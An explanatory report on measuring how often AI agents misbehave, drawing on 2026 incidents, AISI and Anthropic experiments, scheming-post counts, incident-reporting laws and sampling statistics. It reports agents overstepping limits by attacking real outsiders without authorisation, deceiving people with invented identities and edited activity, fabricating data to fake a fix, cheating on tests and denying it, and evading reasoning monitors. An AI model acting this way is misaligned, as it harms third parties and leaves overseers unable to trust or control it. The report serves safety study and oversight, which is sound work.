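Unlike the other disclosures, AISI's included the total number of runs, which was 122 across seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, spread over ten of those runs. The AI Incident Database covers all 19 in a single entry, so the same events could appear in a chart as 19, ten or one.

Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and the other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows per-run rates calculated from AISI's counts, with approximate 95% intervals.

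| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

These intervals are too narrow because they assume each run was independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Without that effort, some of the later runs might have gone as planned.

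The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. These conditions don't explain all the behaviour, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

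Someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet hasn't told it to attack anything, and the task is usually possible. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### A planned test of GPT-6 Astra

Souly and colleagues at AISI then built a test based on the summer's incidents. As in an attribution study, the incidents defined the class of events to examine, and the researchers could count successes and failures.

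They told an AI model which situations were likely to draw out the behaviour and had it write 100 scenarios. Each scenario placed an agent in a difficult hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the agent could reach, so no real system was at risk. They ran each scenario five times, with the developer's filters off.

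GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5, tested on fewer scenarios, never did. If we treat the change from Sol to Astra as the cause and use Sol's rate as p0, the risk ratio (RR) is about 4.6. Some runs ended while the agent was still stuck on an early step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

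The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as the model. The researchers took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), so leaving the sentence out made an attack about six times as likely.

Those ten scenarios are also a small example of selection. Their rate of 52% is far above the 29.2% in the main results because the researchers picked them for drawing out bad behaviour. All 100 scenarios were selected in a similar but milder way, since the team had asked for situations likely to cause trouble.

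Astra behaved as it did partly because no supervisor was present. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, which the older models never did. The reply was always an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated that message as permission. A human who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

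Astra also often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes used this to justify an attack. It did so more often than the older models, so part of the ratio of 4.6 may reflect how readily each model suspected a simulation, but Souly and colleagues couldn't determine how much. They point out that Astra also attacked targets it had described as real, and that some of the simulation flaws it reported didn't exist.

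Across its alignment evaluations as a whole, however, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Both rankings may be right. Astra could behave better in most tasks but worse when a hard task gives it a reason to overstep. Its overall record would then depend on how many of its tasks resembled AISI's scenarios. The ratio of 4.6 therefore doesn't show how the two models compare in ordinary use.

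### Counting posts about scheming

Posts by people using agents in their daily work avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they don't show how many times agents were used in total. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group.

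The researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared conversation, and either described suspicious behaviour or expressed a reaction such as shock. They found 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap AI model discarded about 95% of these, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each remaining post on a nine-point scale. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

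| | First month | Last month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | about 53,450 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

The two lower rows show that general talk about AI problems grew much more slowly than the incidents did. This is a useful check, but it can't isolate a change in the models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the rise may come from a greater tendency to misbehave, heavier use of agents, or more attention to well-documented cases. Under the count formula, the last two could be enough to explain the rise. If use of agents tripled and each failure became 1.7 times as likely to appear in a convincing post, the count would rise 5.1 times with no change in failures per use.

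The total also depends on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) got the minimum score for inclusion, 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misconduct or some doubt about credibility. Raising the cut-off by one point would leave 182 incidents. Two human experts who scored 52 posts had an agreement of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the stronger model had an agreement of 0.77 with their combined scores. Scoring errors could therefore change the total a great deal, but they would distort the growth only if they became more or less common over the five months.

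Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake or misleading, and that their software may have merged separate incidents or counted the same one twice. They compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The comparison is apt because notoriety bias can affect both.

Much of what the researchers counted as "scheming-related" isn't scheming in the strict sense, because the category includes misaligned acts that an agent made no attempt to hide. In the only incident to score 8, an agent openly published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code. The researchers found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or faking good behaviour during training, although users would rarely be able to see either.

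Many of the posts also rely on the model's own explanation. One coding agent invented data to make a bug look fixed, then told the user it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The invented data are evidence of misconduct, but the stated motive may be plausible without being true. Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own incidents. In July, Claude's repeated statements that its targets were part of a simulation led Anthropic to report that Claude had apparently believed this. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary, and that Anthropic shouldn't have relied on Claude's statements alone.

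### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warned about this kind of evidence before any of the 2026 incidents. They compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and never developed a strong theory. They urged researchers studying AI scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

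Anecdotes again lack a denominator. If a chimpanzee makes the signs for "water" and "bird" when it sees a swan, this is weaker evidence of language if the animal made thousands of other pairs of signs that day and nobody wrote down the meaningless ones.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept several criticisms of laboratory work on scheming, including that the experiments can be artificial and may push models towards bad behaviour. They reply that monitoring real use avoids those problems. This is a good answer to the criticism about artificiality, and the monitoring supports the claim that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories. It doesn't answer the criticism that the evidence is anecdotal, because there is no count of the total interactions from which the 698 screenshots were drawn.

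Controlled experiments gave a better answer. A year later, AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues worked, was counting runs and changing one sentence at a time. Anthropic took its incident transcripts, changed the evidence the model saw at chosen points, and let it continue many times. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 continued even as signs that its targets were real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

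The same method showed that a single transcript can mislead. In one incident, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When the researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack. The original run had made the model look more careful than it normally was.

These experiments start from transcripts chosen because something went wrong, so they still can't show how often such behaviour occurs in general. They also don't resolve Summerfield and colleagues' concern about attributing human traits to models. Anthropic attributes the incidents to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", which describe the pattern of behaviour well but may imply more about the model's inner life than the evidence supports.

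### Misconduct that nobody notices

Misconduct that is well hidden or does no damage rarely becomes public. The Hugging Face break-in revealed some of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Outsiders might not have learned about any of this if the agents had never reached another company.

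The independent review of the incident couldn't establish what happened before 7 July. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

Systematic checks find far more misconduct than the news reports. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat in at least some of its hacking tests by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often didn't admit to cheating, so relying on their own reports would have produced an undercount.

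Automated monitoring can miss misconduct too. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI found that Astra could evade this kind of monitoring, mostly in tests that instructed it to try.

Suppose that agents commit 1,000 well-hidden acts, each with a 1% chance of being discovered, and 100 clumsy ones, each with a 50% chance. The record will contain about ten well-hidden acts and 50 clumsy ones, so about 83% of recorded misconduct will be clumsy even though 91% of all misconduct is well hidden. If the agents learn to hide half of the clumsy acts well, the number of recorded cases will drop from about 60 to about 36 while the amount of misconduct stays the same.

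These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Because some misconduct may be hidden, a fall in reported incidents wouldn't by itself show that agents had become safer. But the possibility of hidden misconduct isn't evidence that it is common, since the same argument could support any figure.

### What the cases prove regardless of selection

A recorded case can support three claims, and the 2026 incidents establish one of them, existence, beyond reasonable doubt. Agents built on models from at least two developers acted against real outsiders without authorisation, sometimes for many hours. The evidence includes full transcripts and accounts from victims and platforms. The incidents show that safety training does not always prevent such conduct.

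The cases also count as misalignment in the sense used here, because the developers and testers didn't intend the actions. The agents needn't have had aims of their own. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete their task. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the break-in for Hugging Face, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

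An agent can deceive people while pursuing its assigned task. In AISI's most serious case, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it invented identities to pressure the software's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged its code, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The incidents also exposed a gap in testing. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't revealed that its models could behave this badly, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took such action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

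## What data would allow a fair estimate for AI systems?

Anthropic's new exercise and AISI's tests give failure rates for situations designed to cause trouble. Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use requires a random sample of that use and a reliable way to detect failures in it. Laws that make developers report serious incidents will make the record less dependent on press coverage, but their reporting thresholds are high, and the American laws don't require developers to report the total number of uses in which the failures occurred. Outside evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though the companies still control much of what the evaluators can see and publish.

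### Reporting required by law

Until now, a failure has usually entered the record because a journalist wrote about it and an editor accepted it. A reporting law instead requires the developer to report any incident that meets a legal threshold, even if nobody outside the company has heard of it.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest ("frontier") models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
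| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers of systems for uses such as hiring or medical devices | National regulators | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | December 2027 at the earliest |

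In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so no company had been required to report under it by the end of the year.

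California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, though it includes breaches of fundamental rights.

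These thresholds leave out a great deal. Mission Local reported that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI thinks the legal position is far from clear. If the official is right, the state's count will omit one of the best-documented attacks by AI agents on an outside company.

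Detection also remains a problem, because the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One of its proposals was to require monitoring during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), which would address detection more directly than a shorter deadline. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state has to review only the developers' reports.

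The developer then has to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report. Paeth and colleagues found that uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable in incident records, so two careful companies could report different numbers of incidents after the same events.

Outsiders won't see the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. Readers won't be able to compare companies or check whether an incident belongs in the total.

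The summary may not give a rate either. A California report must contain the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the number of times the model had been used. New York asks for the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But New York's regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It could perhaps use that power to ask for a denominator.

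A lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much a public list can miss. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, the public knew of at most a third of the cases the company knew about. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and a rate can't be calculated without the number of test runs.

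### What aviation gets from voluntary reports

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names. The US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, so they have a reason to describe errors that harmed nobody and that no journalist would have noticed.

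NASA warns that these reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more likely to report than others. Like the recorded AI failures, the reports give only a minimum count of how many problems occurred.

Airlines must notify investigators of every accident, and regulators know roughly how many hours aircraft fly, so aviation can calculate accident rates without relying on confidential reports. Many airlines also analyse data from routine flights, whether or not anything went wrong. A confidential reporting scheme for AI could reveal new kinds of failure, especially if engineers could report near misses without risking their jobs, but calculating a rate would also require similar data on routine use.

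### How many ordinary uses are enough?

In a random sample of conversations or agent runs, the total number of cases is known, and no user, journalist or company lawyer decides which ones are included. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations showed that such sampling is practical for chatbots. For agents, a company would draw runs at random from its logs, including uneventful ones.

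Estimating the rate of rare failures requires very large samples. If failures occur at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. A researcher who finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

| Sampled uses, none of which failed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible with 100 million uses |
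|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

A system can therefore pass a few hundred test runs without a failure and still fail a very large number of times once millions of people use it. Finding one failure also leaves the rate uncertain, since one failure in 30,000 runs is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400.

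Measuring improvement is even harder, because researchers would need about 470,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the samples are independent. In a test like AISI's, if the five runs of each of the 100 scenarios always ended the same way, 500 runs without a failure would count as only 100 independent samples, and the upper limit would be 3% instead of 0.6%. Conversations with the same user are also not fully independent.

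A company can learn more from a sample by including more of the risky uses. Suppose agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100,000 are hard security tasks. The security tasks fail 1 time in 1,000, and the rest fail 1 time in a million. A simple random sample of 30,000 runs would include about 300 security tasks and probably no failures. If the company instead drew 15,000 runs from each group, it could expect about 15 failures among the security tasks. It would then weight each group by its true size, as with the climate studies.

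An agent's failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per action or per run. One run may include thousands of actions, so the rate per action can be thousands of times lower. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a week-long task needs the rate for runs of about that length.

Even a perfect sample describes only the model and the uses it came from. A company that releases a new model, or starts giving agents access to payments, has to sample again.

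### When most alarms are false

People can't read millions of conversations, so companies use AI classifiers to search for failures. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a serious failure, and that a classifier flags all of those but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. About 91% of the flags would be false, and a company that counted every flag as a failure would report about 11 times the true rate.

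A researcher who knew the false-positive rate exactly could subtract the 1,000 false flags. But if the estimate of that rate were off by 10%, the subtraction would be off by 100, which is also the number of real failures. The corrected failure rate could then come out at zero or at twice the true rate.

Changing the classifier can also create a trend. If an update halved the false-positive rate, the number of flags would fall 45%, from about 1,100 to 600, without any change in the AI system's behaviour.

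It is safer to have people read the flagged conversations, and there are only 1,100 of them. Finding the failures the classifier missed takes much more work. If people read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures, the 3/n rule still gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 missed failures in the million. To lower that limit to about 100, they would have to read 30,000 and find none.

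Testers can also give the classifier examples of known misconduct and count how many it catches. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier that year, with a similar result. These tests are good evidence that the monitors can miss misconduct, but the share they miss in practice depends on how often agents behave like the testers.

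### Estimating what two lists missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then making a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The same reasoning can estimate how many incidents are missing from both of two lists.

Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 appear on both. The first list contains 30 of the 150 incidents on the second, or 20%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is

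200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. Because only 30 incidents appear on both lists, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 700 to 1,300, even if chance is the only source of error.

The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Publicity breaks that assumption. If well-publicized incidents tend to appear on both lists, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too small. With 60 shared incidents instead of 30, the estimate would fall to 500.

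Incidents that never make the news cause a larger error. Suppose both lists draw only on news reports, and one incident in ten gets reported. The estimate of 1,000 then covers only reported incidents, and the true total is 10,000. Comparing the lists more carefully would not reveal the other 9,000.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If the analyst recognises only 20 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 1,500. This could easily happen with AI incidents, because the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database divide events into entries differently.

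The existing public lists suit this method poorly. MIT's tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would suggest that no incidents are missing. The OECD's monitor has its own entries, but it and the database both rely heavily on news. The database also depends on what a few people find. According to its tally, its editor, Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents, and the next most active named contributor has added 93.

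A developer's monitoring logs and reports from outside companies that detected an intrusion would make a better pair of lists, since neither depends on the press. Clumsy attacks would still be more likely to appear on both, so the estimate would probably be too low, but it would be a useful minimum. California's anonymised totals won't help, because an analyst has to know which incidents appear on both lists.

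### Who could check the figures?

AI companies hold most of this evidence about their own systems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed in January that outside evaluators have often had limited access, information and time. In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it said that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. By early November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one of them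 on misalignment.

METR can examine Anthropic's methods and the conduct of its internal agents, but it still can't access customer data, so it can't reread a sample of customers' conversations to check how often Claude fails them. As a compromise, METR could choose the sample and the definitions, and Anthropic's staff could read the conversations.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in a tier that needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which could produce the same publication bias as in climate research. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that such commercial ties should disqualify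 an evaluator.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error.
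- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.

None of these assignments includes estimating how often failures occur in ordinary use. Apollo will see behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged, which should help it judge false alarms. It would also need a random sample of unflagged runs to measure how many failures those systems miss.

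Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

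*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. For a failure rate, the delay matters less than whether the result is published at all. If the companies announced every assessment when it began, outsiders could at least see which ones never produced a report.

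Governments could make such checks compulsory. Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI about its incidents. His complaint alleges that the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. The court has not yet tested those claims.
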